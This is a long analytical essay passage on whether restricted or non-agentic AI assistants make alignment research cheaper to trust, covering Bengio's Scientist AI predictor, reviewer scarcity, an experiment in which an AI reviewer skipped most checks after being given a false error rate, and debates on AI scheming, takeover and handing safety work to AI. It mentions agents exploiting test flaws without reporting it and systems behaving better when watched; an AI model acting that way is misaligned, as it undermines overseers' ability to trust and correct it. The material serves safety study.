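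Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the institute, replied that most important plans are harder to display than a route. A plan to cure a disease has countless consequences, so the system has to choose which to show. If it leaves out the one the user would have objected to, being free to refuse the plan doesn't protect the user. Applied to net research value, his objection is that a tool reduces the work of containing the system but not the work of checking its advice.

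The essayist Gwern Branwen raised a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that agents will displace tools even if tools are safer. A system that waits for a person to approve each step is slower than one that acts on its own, so companies and armies that use agents will have an advantage. Agents can also become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use their computing time.

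Much as Gwern predicted, AI companies have since turned language models that only answered questions into agents that browse the web and write software. This shows that the market rewards agents, but a safety team can still choose a slower tool if it saves enough in trust cost. Gwern's point about intelligence is harder to answer, because it implies that agents' lead in raw output will grow as they learn from their own experiments. The savings in trust cost would have to grow with it.

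### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, leads the most developed attempt to design a powerful AI that remains a tool. The two main parts of his group's proposed Scientist AI are a world model, which produces theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine, which uses these theories to answer questions with probabilities. The group wanted it to help human scientists, check the actions that AI agents propose, and help people build superintelligence more safely than agents could.

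*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the safety argument mathematically. It traces much of the danger in current systems to two stages of training, both of which the new design changes. A language model first learns to imitate human writing and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward it for answers that people approve of, which encourages it to influence people.

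**Claims are recorded differently from facts in the training data.** Before training, software converts the source texts into statements. Most become records that somebody said something, with details such as the source and date. If a character in a novel says that machines should resist being switched off, the system learns that an author wrote that line. It has to explain why people write such things, but it has no reason to adopt the view. Only direct measurements, finished computations, proved statements and hypotheses under consideration are written as plain facts.

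**Training rewards only a good fit to the data.** The predictor learns to estimate how likely a statement is given the data and its prior assumptions, a probability statisticians call the Bayesian posterior. It can predict how a liar would behave without lying itself. Its training must not depend on what happens after people use its answers. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor disinterested because its training doesn't reward one outcome over another.

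**Separate code, called the scaffold, controls which answers the system releases.** It uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specific harm if the system gives an answer and if it doesn't. If answering raises that probability by more than a set amount, the system withholds the answer. The same test can serve as a guardrail on actions that another AI system proposes.

A predictor might still turn out dangerous by accident. The 2026 paper argues that this is unlikely, because the predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster could happen only if the predictor gave falsely reassuring answers to 20 separate questions, and that one in ten possible predictors got any particular question wrong. If the mistakes were unrelated, only one predictor in 10²⁰ would get all 20 wrong. Training never rewards causing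 harm, so it would not favour that rare predictor. Bengio and colleagues prove a version of this argument that bounds the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor.

Much depends on whether the mistakes are in fact unrelated. The bound assumes that dangerous predictors are rare among the possible ones and that training does not favour them by accident, and the paper argues for both assumptions. The paper also measures safety against what one could reasonably conclude from the data, not against the truth. If the data contain no sign of some hazard, a predictor that follows the data can give falsely reassuring answers to all 20 questions. The paper's guarantee does not cover such honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

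The predictor is still a design. The 2025 paper is a research plan, and the 2026 paper provides a mathematical argument. It lists requirements for the step that turns source texts into records of claims, but gives no finished algorithm. Nobody can yet compare the predictor's accuracy with that of the best general agents, or test whether it stays disinterested.

If it worked, it would save a lot of work, but only of certain kinds. Auditors would not have to worry that the predictor behaved better when watched, so its record on past questions would be good evidence about similar new ones. It would need no monitor to stop it from filling in web forms. The 2025 paper also expects the system to become safer as developers add computing power, because training has a single best solution and more computing brings the system closer to it. The effort needed to trust the system would then stop rising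 with its ability. But "honest" in these papers means only that the answers are calibrated and not strategic. They can still be wrong, so reviewers would still have to check them.

### Narrow agents

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues also discuss making agents less dangerous by limiting their knowledge to one field, allowing them fewer actions, or letting them plan only a short way ahead. They would add a guardrail as well. A narrow agent still pursues a goal, which people may have specified badly. It may also have learned a slightly different goal from the one they intended, a difference nobody notices until the agent meets a situation that did not come up in training.

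This puts the trust cost of narrow agents somewhere between that of general agents and that of predictors. Suppose an agent only tunes the settings of training runs and has no access to anything else. People would need to watch only a few types of action, and most mistakes would only waste computing time. They would still need to watch the agent because it could raise its score by exploiting a flaw in the test, and its narrowness would give it no reason to report doing so.

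### Objections to non-agentic assistants

A predictor can become the main part of an agent. Someone could write a short program that lists possible actions, asks the predictor which is most likely to achieve a goal, takes that action and repeats. The program would pursue the goal even though the predictor had none. The 2026 paper accepts that its guarantees don't prevent this. It argues that any goal-seeking would happen in code that people can read, with a guardrail on each action, whereas an ordinary agent's goals are hidden among billions of learned numbers.

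That is a real advantage, but reading the code reveals only the program's goal, not the plans it will find, and a simple goal can lead to a harmful plan. A group that builds such a program therefore still has to do most of the work needed to trust an agent. This is less of a problem if researchers ask the questions themselves and decide what to do with the answers. But they would work more slowly and, if Gwern's argument is right, face constant pressure to automate the next step.

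Useful research also needs experiments. Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor can design experiments without being an agent. Suppose two theories of why a model deceives its users are equally likely. Both theories predict the same result for one possible experiment, so running it would not help to choose between them. For another experiment, one theory predicts a certain result with 90 percent probability and the other with 10 percent. A predictor can supply these probabilities, and simple code can then select the second experiment, which on average removes about half of the uncertainty between the theories.

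Someone still has to run the experiment. If an agent runs it, the group must monitor and contain that agent, though perhaps less closely, because the agent only has to follow a fixed design. Some people think only systems with dangerous abilities could contribute enough to alignment research. If they are right, a cheap and trustworthy predictor would reduce the safeguards needed for work that mattered little.

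Predictions can also change what people do. An election forecast, for example, may affect how people vote, and a system could in principle learn to make forecasts that come true because it made them. The 2025 paper suggests asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the Scientist AI doesn't exist or has no effect. A guardrail could also block answers that would influence events in unacceptable ways. In the 2026 design, training never uses the effects of an answer, so the predictor does not learn to steer people.

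A predictor's answers can influence research even if it has no motive to influence it. If it gives a proposed safety method a 5 percent chance of working, researchers will probably work on something else, and nobody will find out whether the prediction was wrong. A group could limit the damage by testing a few randomly chosen methods that the predictor rated poorly, but this would add to the work of auditing.

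The ban on feedback could also be hard to keep. AI companies routinely improve their products by observing which versions users prefer. The 2026 paper rules this out, because the results of using one predictor must not affect the selection of the next. If a company trained five predictors and kept the one whose answers its researchers found most helpful, it would be selecting for an effect on people, even if every training run had followed the rules. Over many rounds, this might favour predictors whose answers please researchers. To keep the guarantee, a company would have to compare predictors only on how well they fit the data, even if that meant discarding the version its staff liked best.

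A more basic objection to most restricted assistants available today is that limited skill does not imply honesty. A chatbot without tools, or a model that knows nothing about viruses, could still flatter a researcher or describe a weak result as a strong one. The safety argument for Scientist AI relies on how developers would prepare the data and train the predictor, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary language model just because it has been disconnected from the internet.

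Disconnecting the model prevents it from sending a false tip to the police and removes much of the need to monitor its actions. A group that switches from an agent to a chatbot can therefore reasonably spend less on containment and monitoring, but it has no similar reason to audit the chatbot's answers less or to trust them more than the agent's.

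## Reviewers as the limiting resource

Checking, repair and auditing all need people who understand the work, and a research group has a limited number of their hours. Which assistant is better can depend on whether the group runs out of reviewer time or worthwhile tasks first.

### Scarce reviewers or scarce tasks

Suppose a team has 100 hours of reviewer time a week and must choose between the two assistants in the worked example. Each minute of checking and repair there yielded 2.8 minutes of net value with the restricted assistant and 1.2 with the unrestricted one. With the unrestricted assistant, the reviewers get through about 31 outputs a week, for a net value of 119 hours. With the restricted assistant, they get through about 100 smaller outputs, for a net value of 284 hours. The team should compare assistants by net value per reviewer hour, which is more than twice as high with the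 restricted one.

The restricted assistant wins only if the team has enough work that suits it, because it needs 42 tasks a week to match the unrestricted assistant's total. If the team has just 30 worthwhile tasks, its reviewers can check everything either assistant produces, so the comparison should be per task. The unrestricted assistant then wins by 114 hours to 85. Splitting large tasks into small ones would create more work for the restricted assistant, but some questions can't be split. For example, the team may have sound answers about ten parts of a safety argument and still not know whether the whole argument holds.

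A team can also use both assistants. If 20 tasks suit the restricted assistant, the team could check its work on those first and spend the remaining 80 hours checking the unrestricted assistant's work. That gives about 152 hours of net value, more than either assistant would give alone, though the team still has to monitor and contain the unrestricted one. Scientists already divide work similarly. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) found that scientists use general language models mainly for analysis, coding and manuscripts, and specialised models for predictions and classification within a field, with little overlap.

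Reviewers who are short of time should also check each output less thoroughly, because another one is waiting. In the example, yield per reviewer minute peaks at about 125 minutes of checking for an unrestricted output, down from 180, and 33 minutes for a restricted one, down from 48. This assumes someone other than the reviewers deals with missed errors. The restricted assistant still yields about 2.4 times as much per reviewer minute. But reviewers miss more errors with these shorter checks, leaving them in 2.5 percent of unrestricted outputs and 0.7 percent of restricted ones.

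### What researchers say about checking

Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that, of the surveyed scientists who saved time with AI, 89 percent spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46 percent spent more than a quarter.

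For someone who saves seven hours a week, losing a quarter of that means losing an hour and three-quarters. The loss matters, but most of the gain remains.

A backlog of untested hypotheses is also a different problem from a shortage of reviewers. About 44 percent of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. A biologist with fifty new ideas may be waiting for a laboratory, and an alignment team may be waiting for computing power. Work that is quick to check wouldn't help either much unless it helped them choose which experiments to run.

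These figures are self-reported by scientists. The survey recruited them through online panels, so it may have reached too many frequent AI users. People can also badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. The programmers METR studied thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

Usage records avoid this problem but don't show what happens outside the chat. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academics sent to ChatGPT. The academics asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed more expertise. But a scientist who spent a day testing an answer elsewhere would look the same in these records as one who believed it at once.

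*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) studied 506 written accounts from a 2025 survey, each describing one occasion when a researcher used AI for programming. In 52.8 percent of the accounts, the researcher ran the code to see whether it worked. Just under a fifth mentioned reading it. Only 2.8 percent mentioned automated tests, 2.0 percent another person's review and 0.4 percent a second AI tool. Respondents' confidence in their checking was not reliably related to which checks they described, or how many. It was more closely related to how much they trusted the tool and themselves.

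Some of the researchers probably did more checking than they wrote down. Most were at American universities and most used the ChatGPT of mid-2025, so an AI company's engineers may well test more. Light checking also doesn't prove that reviewers are scarce. The researchers may have lacked time, but they may also have trusted the code too much or had little at stake, as when the code only set the colours of a chart.

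In most of the accounts, the person who asked for the code also decided whether to accept it. Checking then takes time from that person's own research, so a group can be short of reviewers even if it has no separate reviewing staff.

### Submissions and volunteer reviewers

Journals and conferences offer a longer record of how the amount of new work compares with the number of people available to check it. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites publishers' figures showing that submissions rose in 2025 by about 20 percent at Elsevier and by more than 30 percent at Springer Nature. In one large submission system, invitations to review more than doubled between 2018 and 2024, while the acceptance rate fell from 43 to 22 percent. These figures imply that editors had to send more than twice as many invitations to get roughly the same number of acceptances, while submissions kept growing.

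*The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) reports that the preprint server arXiv received 26.8 percent more papers in the first eight months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. If its moderators' total hours had stayed the same, they would have had about a fifth less time for each paper. In mathematics, the number of authors with at least ten papers in eight months rose from 107 to 289. The paper does not estimate how much of the growth AI caused. arXiv had already tightened its rules on who may submit, citing an increase in unscientific papers and the burden on staff.

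Machine learning is the field closest to alignment research. In a social media post, Hiemstra (2026) put submissions to ICLR 2027, one of the field's main conferences, at 60,000, and shared another user's claim that this was more than in all earlier years combined. The count is second-hand. NeurIPS (2026), another main conference, says it invited 1,021 people to review workshop proposals and recruited 353. Each of the 454 valid proposals still got at least two reviewers, which is fewer than three reviews per person if no proposal had more than two.

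This evidence applies only indirectly to an AI company, because a company pays its reviewers, can assign them to a task and can tell its assistants to produce less. Google DeepMind's project on the Erdős problems is a closer parallel. It used an AI verifier for the initial screening because there were too few experts.

### Checking that people put off

A group that is short of reviewers can postpone some checking. *Managing Verification Debt* counts postponed checking as debt only once somebody uses the unchecked work in a later claim or decision. An AI-generated guess about why a model deceives its users can stay in a notebook for months without harm, but if a colleague designs a monitor around it, somebody needs to check it. Every experiment that then relies on the monitor makes a mistake more damaging, and people gradually forget which parts of the reasoning had evidence behind them.

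The paper recommends decision gates. Before an important step, a named person either confirms that people have checked the claims the step depends on or openly accepts the remaining risk. The group also keeps a map linking each claim to its sources, assumptions and tests. If a test later fails, the map shows which conclusions need rechecking.

Checking work only when a decision depends on it could make reviewers less scarce. Suppose an unrestricted assistant writes 1,000 analyses, and a decision to release a model depends on 20 of them. Only those 20 need a careful check, so dividing reviewer hours by total output would exaggerate the shortage. But somebody has to pick the 20, often from a quick look at each analysis, and AI can make a quick look less informative.

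### When good work is harder to pick out

Achim models this problem in scientific publishing, with researchers who submit work, an editor who decides how closely to review it, and reviewers who volunteer their time.

1. Researchers know how promising their own projects are, but the editor doesn't. The editor sees only a project's scope, meaning how ambitious and extensive the work is.
2. While research is expensive to produce, weaker researchers find broad projects not worth the effort. Broad scope is therefore a sign of quality, and the editor can use it to direct reviewers to the better work.
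3. As AI makes broad projects cheap, weaker researchers can imitate stronger ones.
4. The editor can respond by demanding even broader projects, which take longer to review. Another response is to make imitation less rewarding, by giving strong work less scrutiny than it deserves and weak work more.
5. An hour of reviewing now establishes less knowledge. Reviewers in the model volunteer according to how much their time achieves, so they offer fewer hours.

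For example, suppose a deeper review is worth 10 units to a weak researcher, but adding enough scope to get one takes effort worth 12, so the researcher won't do it. If AI cuts that effort to 3, imitation becomes worthwhile. To prevent it, the editor could demand more than three times as much extra scope, assuming effort rises in proportion to scope, but reviewers would have to read it all. The alternative is to cut the benefit of a deeper review to 3 or less.

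Achim proves that beyond some level of technology, making research easier never increases reviewer time or verified knowledge and may reduce both, even if the editor always makes the best possible choice. The decline can level off once the editor stops trying to tell researchers apart. The loss occurs because the editor can't see quality directly. If the editor could, easier research would never reduce reviewer time or verified knowledge. A flood of papers isn't the cause, since the number of researchers is fixed.

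Some evidence supports the first part of the mechanism. Achim cites a 2025 study in which more sophisticated writing was associated with a better chance of publication for papers written by people, but a worse chance for papers written with AI help.

The model only partly fits a single laboratory. Staff reviewers draw a salary, so the company can keep them reviewing when the work becomes less rewarding. Authors and reviewers share an employer, who can look at a researcher's past results and at the full record of what an AI agent did. An assistant also doesn't choose an ambitious project to win a reviewer's attention, because its user normally sets the scope. These differences bring a laboratory closer to the case where quality is visible and making research easier to produce does no harm.

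But even people who work in the same building may not be able to tell how good a particular output is. A long, careful report used to suggest that a colleague had spent weeks on a question, but a manager deciding which of fifty AI-written reports to read first can't draw that conclusion. An assistant's record on the same type of question would help the manager choose, whether or not the assistant is restricted.

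Achim also assumes that reviewers' time does not become cheaper as AI improves. He shows that better checking technology would raise, or at least not lower, both verified knowledge and the time reviewers offer. His assumption about reviewers' time may be the most doubtful one for an AI company, which has AI systems that can review.

### An AI reviewer with the wrong error rate

In Lijo's experiment on over-trust, an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked draft one-page briefs, each with nine figures from companies' quarterly accounts. Each brief contained either no planted error or one, such as a figure from the wrong period. The reviewer could look up one line of the accounts at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours. Checking all nine figures therefore counted as 27 minutes and was worth doing if more than 4.5 percent of briefs had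 an error.

When Lijo told the reviewer that the error rate was 3 percent instead of the true 30 percent, the reviewer skipped most of the lookups and let errors through. By the stated figures, this saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused 135 minutes of later work.

The reviewer corrected a wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed the error, so it missed errors only when it never looked at such a line. It did roughly what its instructions implied for a 3 percent error rate, and a person who believed that number might have done the same.

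Warning the reviewer helped little. In another version, Lijo told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3 percent figure unverified and then checked nothing. A group could instead fix the number of lookups in advance or withhold the error rate. When Lijo told the reviewer nothing about the drafter, it checked every line of all 20 drafts.

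An AI reviewer saves human time only if somebody either knows how often the assistant under review makes mistakes or requires the reviewer to check its work regardless. Measuring the error rate takes audits, and people have to do at least some of them. The experiment tested one model on figures with exact answers, so it gives no direct evidence about fuzzy tasks, where there is no exact answer to look up.

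Lijo also compared two arrangements, one in which the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote drafts and Sonnet checked them, and one in which Sonnet did the whole job. Neither let an error through, but the pair cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long. Haiku's drafts had no errors, so all the checking was wasted. Haiku is a weaker general model, not a restricted one, but if a group needs its best model to check everything a lesser assistant writes, it may as well have the best model do the work.

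### Restricted models as reviewers

A group could reverse these roles and have a restricted model check an unrestricted one. Lijo did not test this, since his reviewer was the stronger model. But a proof checker is about as restricted as a reviewer can be, and proof checkers needed only minutes to check the Riemann proof. Lijo's reviewer also needed very little freedom, because its only tool showed it one line of accounts at a time. Both had a settled procedure to follow, though, and most alignment research has none.

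Without such a procedure, the restriction can keep a reviewer from catching problems. A reviewer that knows nothing about computer security may not notice that an agent's change to a script has opened a way into the company's network. A non-agentic reviewer can't rerun an experiment. It can read the log, but the agent under review may have written it.

Restricted reviewers would have some advantages. A narrow model trained separately might not share the blind spots of the assistant it checks, as a second copy of that assistant would. A reviewer that can't act also needs less containment, which is partly why the Scientist AI proposal includes using its predictor to guard other systems. But if restricted models prove to be good reviewers, unrestricted assistants will take less effort to use, which weakens the case for restricting the assistants that do the research.

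### If AI review becomes cheap

AI review costs very little. The sessions in Lijo's experiment would have cost $9.27 in total at list prices, or less than two cents each.

Suppose AI help lets the reviewers in the worked example find errors six times faster, whichever assistant wrote the output. The average time to find an error falls from 60 minutes to 10 for the unrestricted assistant and from 10 to less than 2 for the restricted one. The net value of an output rises to 410 minutes for the unrestricted assistant and 215 for the restricted one. The restricted assistant's share of the unrestricted one's net value falls from 75 percent to a little over half, so it has lost nearly all of its gain over the raw comparison. Its lead per reviewer minute shrinks from 2.4 times to 1.4 times.

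If errors become about sixteen times faster to find, the restricted assistant loses that lead too. Repairing an error still takes an hour whichever assistant made it, and that hour is a larger share of the restricted assistant's smaller output. A team short of reviewers would then do better with the unrestricted assistant, unless AI could take over the repairs as well.

Real gains would be more uneven than this. An AI reviewer can compare a report with its sources, but it can't determine from reading whether the forecasting model has picked the better of two untried methods. Faster searching also wouldn't remove the errors that no reviewer finds. AI review should help most with crisp outputs, which can be checked against something definite, and these include much of the work where a restricted assistant could save reviewers time. Human reviewers may stay scarce for longer on fuzzy work, but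 restricting the assistant does little to make that work easier to check.

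## Contributions that restriction removes

The comparisons so far measured an assistant's work by its average value per output, such as the 480 or 240 minutes of human labour in the worked example. This average is misleading if most of a field's progress comes from a few results. A restriction that removes one output in a hundred barely reduces an assistant's total output, but the one it removes may be the idea that everybody else would have built on.

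### How much a few results can be worth

Researchers often describe very unequal quantities, such as wealth, with a Pareto distribution. If the least valuable output is worth m, the share of outputs worth more than x is (m/x)^α. A lower exponent α means more inequality. For any α above 1, the most valuable fraction p of outputs holds this share of the total value:

p^(1 − 1/α)

The top 1 percent of outputs account for 10 percent of the value if the exponent is 2, 22 percent if it is 1.5, and 46 percent if it is 1.2.

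Real research seems to be about this unequal. In a 1998 study of citations to 783,339 papers, the physicist Sidney Redner found that the most-cited papers fit a Pareto distribution with an exponent of about 2. In 2000 the economists F. M. Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff found that, across eight sets of inventions, the most profitable tenth of each set earned between 48 and 93 percent of its financial returns. If those returns followed a Pareto distribution, the exponents would run from about 1.5 down to barely above 1.

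Citations and profits don't measure the value of alignment research. Famous papers attract citations partly because they are famous, and a very important safety result can earn nothing. Nobody seems to have measured how unequal the value of alignment research is, so any choice of exponent is a guess.

Suppose the restricted assistant in the worked example cannot produce the top 1 percent of its results, while its outputs still take the same time to check and repair. The unrestricted assistant still has a net value of 228 minutes per output, or 1.2 minutes for each minute of checking and repair.

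| Exponent | Raw value lost | Restricted assistant's net value | Share of the unrestricted one's | Net value per reviewer minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loss | 0% | 170 minutes | 75% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 10% | 146 minutes | 64% | 2.4 |
| 1.5 | 22% | 118 minutes | 52% | 2.0 |
| 1.2 | 46% | 59 minutes | 26% | 1.0 |

The raw comparison put the restricted assistant at 50 percent. If the missing results account for more than about 23 percent of its value, that figure is too high and the conclusion of the argument for restriction is false. For a team short of reviewers, the restricted assistant keeps its advantage until the missing share reaches about 41 percent.

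The table assumes that restriction removes all of the best results and that nobody else finds them. Restriction might remove only some of them, and somebody else would often find the ones it does remove. If a human researcher reaches the same idea a year later, the loss is a year's delay, which could be trivial or take up all the time available, depending on how fast AI is advancing.

A small gap in ability can eliminate an assistant's best contributions entirely. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, only one of the five AI systems solved any of the open problems.

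### Erratic and steady sources

Whether a team should prefer a brilliant but erratic source of ideas or a reliable one depends on how long the ideas take to check. One in 200 of the erratic source's ideas might be worth 2,000 hours of research and the rest nothing, for an average of 10 hours per idea. The reliable source's ideas might be worth 6 hours each, but people can use them with only an occasional spot check.

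The erratic source yields 9.9 hours per idea if checking an idea takes six minutes, which makes it clearly better than the steady one, but only 5 hours if checking takes five hours, which makes it worse. The two are equal when checking takes four hours. Beyond ten hours, the erratic source is not worth using, because finding the one good idea takes more time than the idea is worth.

The same pattern holds when the value of ideas follows a Pareto distribution with exponent α. When a team looks through n ideas, the value of the best one typically grows in proportion to n^(1/α). If checking took a hundredth of the time, the team could look through a hundred times as many ideas, and the best would be about 10 times as valuable with an exponent of 2 and about 46 times as valuable with an exponent of 1.2. A steady source doesn't produce such exceptional ideas, so faster checking would only save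 the team time.

Biologists asked Evo, a series of AI models that learn from DNA much as a language model learns from text, for new versions of a virus that infects bacteria (Zimmer, 2026). Evo generated 700,000 candidates. The scientists picked the 285 that seemed most likely to succeed, made the DNA and put it into bacteria. According to *Evo 2*, a review by the Arc Institute, which helped build the model, 16 of the 285 worked. Although 94 percent of the selected designs failed, Evo was still very useful because the scientists could tell a design had failed when the bacteria kept growing.

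The case for restriction is harder to make on crisp tasks, which are the easiest to check. An unrestricted assistant can be wrong repeatedly on these tasks and still deliver something like a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A steady source is more useful than an erratic one on fuzzy tasks, which are harder to check, but a restricted assistant is not automatically steady. If people have to check its ideas as thoroughly as anybody else's, it loses the advantage a steady source would have. Narrow models such as Evo can also be erratic and occasionally brilliant.

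### Smart enough to help, too weak to rebel

Joe Rogero, who writes about AI risk on LessWrong, doubts that developers can remove the dangerous skills and keep the ones behind the best results. If they could, these losses would matter little. Responding to Greenblatt's thought experiment about AI systems that outdo the best human experts at AI development, safety research and philosophy, Rogero thinks those abilities, combined with the systems' speed and number, might already be enough to take over the world. Even if a weaker system could solve alignment, he expects it would be smart enough to wonder why it should do so.

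His reasoning starts from ordinary instructions, which always contain conflicts and ambiguities that the AI has to resolve. It can't ask a person about every trade-off or it would never finish anything. If it asks only about the important ones, it has to judge which those are, and that takes skill at reconciling competing aims. An AI with this skill would probably also notice conflicts among its own aims, especially if its job was to spend the equivalent of years thinking about what motivates AI systems. It would then know about any misalignment its developers had left in place.

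Rogero does not present this as a proof. He says that an AI able to solve alignment but unable to rebel would be an unstable equilibrium at best. If the right level of ability does exist, he thinks the range is too narrow for developers to reach with current tools, and that the leading companies would quickly exceed it anyway.

Greenblatt accepts much of this. He does not think people can hand over all safety work to systems too weak to rebel, and he expects the systems that do take over to understand their own motives. But he argues that less capable systems can still improve the situation. People could supervise them closely and use their labour to align the next systems, which would need to be only just capable enough to take over the research. Aligning those should be much easier than aligning a superintelligence. He also thinks systems at that level are reasonably likely not to scheme,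 perhaps even without special effort to prevent it.

Much of the disagreement is about the value of partial progress. Greenblatt considers an AI aligned enough if it reliably pursues the intended aims while people depend on it for safety research, and he thinks ordinary experiments and better monitoring have value of their own. Rogero thinks partial alignment makes a capable AI hardly any safer until the problem is very nearly solved. On his view, almost all the value of alignment research lies in a few last steps, so an assistant that can't take them is nearly worthless, however easy its work is to check.

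A commenter on Rogero's post compared alignment to an excavation. If there is only sand, enough people with shovels will reach the bottom. If there is bedrock under the sand, they will make quick progress at first and then stop. The commenter expects bedrock, but nobody knows yet, and early progress would look the same in both cases.

In a comment on *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do*, a post about making research agents seek the truth, one reader suggested that AI systems without any interesting ideas of their own could speed up safety work by 5 to 10 times if they were cheap, fast and able to finish week-long machine learning tasks alone. A useful restricted assistant would be much like these systems.

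Another reader replied that too little of the work is of this type. If an assistant makes a share f of the work instantaneous and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole becomes at most 1/(1 − f) times faster. A fivefold speedup requires f to be 80 percent, and a tenfold speedup requires 90 percent. In practice the share must be even higher, because people also spend time explaining the tasks, fixing mistakes and learning enough about each experiment to draw conclusions from it. If half of alignment research consists of such tasks, the speedup is less than twofold. The two readers' underlying disagreement was about whether most of what alignment needs is ordinary machine learning research, done without deep new understanding.

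### Decisive results that nobody can check

Yudkowsky has a different objection to this approach. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from AI, he claimed that if a powerful AI's output could stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI, checking it would not be enough for people to use it safely. An AI capable of producing such a plan would consider options that people would never think of, and they could not foresee all the plan's consequences by reading it. A plan they could fully understand would probably be too weak to stop others from building a dangerous AI.

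Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, published a reply the same month. He thought it was a mistake to look for a single decisive act, since AI systems could lower the risk through a combination of advancing alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly, and doing work that leaves a hostile AI fewer easy opportunities. He also expected AI to become useful for alignment well before it became catastrophically dangerous, first by proposing ideas, finding problems with them and suggesting changes. He conceded that this does not eliminate the problem.

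The Riemann proof shows that people can sometimes verify what a far more capable system produces, because a proof checker can confirm a theorem. It does not refute Yudkowsky's claim, which is about actions in the world, because nobody has a similar tool for checking the consequences of a plan.

Neither Yudkowsky's position nor Christiano's supports the strongest objection to restricted assistants. If Yudkowsky is right, the unrestricted assistant's most valuable outputs are unusable, so a team loses nothing by using an assistant that can't produce them, though he would expect the team to fail with either. If Christiano is right, value comes from many contributions, so losing the top few does less damage. Restriction does the most damage when a few ideas matter enormously and experts would recognise them on sight but could not have found them. Mathematics and physics have had many such ideas.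 Whether alignment has them depends on how well its experts can judge ideas they did not think of, and the record on fuzzy questions is not encouraging.

*Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* describes a test that would leave everything after 2020 out of an agent's training data and check whether the agent discovers the key results that came later. A developer could directly measure the loss of the most valuable contributions by running this test on a restricted and an unrestricted assistant and comparing which results each one found. The test would be expensive because it requires training models from scratch, and it would cover only results that people have already recognised as important.

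### The abilities wanted for a handover

The people who have thought hardest about handing safety research to AI want something very different from a narrow assistant. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt and Julian Stastny consider a stage at which AI systems do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, handle outside dangers such as a reckless competitor, and make the strategic decisions. Besides the ability to do AI research and development, they want these systems to have:

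- skill at messy conceptual work, including work close to philosophy
- the ability to anticipate safety problems
- good strategic judgment where feedback is poor or absent
- sound ways of forming beliefs, which they also call wisdom

They suggest matching the best human experts in these things as a reasonable target. Each item is a fuzzy task, and the list roughly describes what narrow training leaves out.

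Greenblatt and Stastny still want to limit ability by handing over only to systems slightly above the minimum needed, because more capable systems are more likely to scheme and harder to oversee. Such systems would be fast enough, perhaps more than 30 times as fast as people. They therefore think developers should bring forward the abilities that safety work needs and avoid making the AI superhuman at things that do not help. This is also a form of restriction, but it leaves out dangerous abilities the work does not need while keeping broad judgment. They also see a use for making an AI extremely good at a few safe and useful things, such as proofs, although other abilities would soon become the bottleneck.

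There may be no set of abilities that lets an AI take over research while staying near human level overall. Handing over research might require an AI that learns new subjects as efficiently as the best human experts. Such an AI could train on far more material than any person sees in a lifetime, and so become superhuman in many other areas. In that case, restricting its abilities would not be enough to keep it near human level.

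Restricted assistants have an easier job than AIs in a full handover, because people keep the decisions. The Redwood Research post allows for partial handovers, in which people rely on AI for some tasks and do the rest themselves until later systems can take over. Narrow or non-agentic assistants could do some of the AI's tasks. But people would still have to do the strategy and conceptual research, which are slow and probably include many of the most important results.

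In July 2026, a LessWrong writer objected to speeding up the abilities that safety needs. The writer argued that current AI systems are poor at AI development because they form beliefs and handle messy concepts badly, and are unreliable when no right answer is available to check against. They are poor at alignment research for nearly the same reasons, so fixing these weaknesses for safety's sake will probably accelerate AI in general and leave less time for slow projects such as arranging a pause. The writer's example is the trick of telling a model to think step by step, which seemed a harmless way to get better answers and helped lead to today's much stronger reasoning models.

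The same writer expects a lack of trust to limit models before a lack of ability does. More capable models may become good at conceptual research without any special effort, but nobody yet knows how to stop them from flattering their users, let alone from doing worse things. Working directly on these problems seems at least as useful as working on research ability, and less risky. The writer is uncertain about all this and would reconsider if somebody showed a narrow ability improving without a more general method behind it.

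Defenders of the handover plan reply that better conceptual skills could let companies make do with smaller models. Scheming also takes other abilities, such as reasoning that leaves no readable trace, and a model could get better at philosophy without getting much better at those. This only helps if a company stops at the smaller model, which requires more restraint than the leading companies have shown so far.

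If the writer is right that alignment and AI development share their bottlenecks, then limiting an assistant's judgment enough to keep it from speeding up AI development would also keep it from doing the best alignment work, as Cotton-Barratt's point about empirical alignment research implied. How far two abilities can be separated is partly an empirical question, and a few developers have measured what a restriction removed.

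### A DNA model without human viruses

Evo 2 is the clearest example. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that the model learned from 9 trillion base pairs of DNA, the paired units that store its information. For safety, the developers left out all viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all plants and animals) but kept those that infect bacteria.

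The model is close to useless inside the gap. Its developers found no correlation between its scores for mutated proteins from human viruses and laboratory measurements of how well those proteins work. When testers tried to get it to write dangerous viral proteins, it produced sequences that the Arc Institute calls "effectively random".

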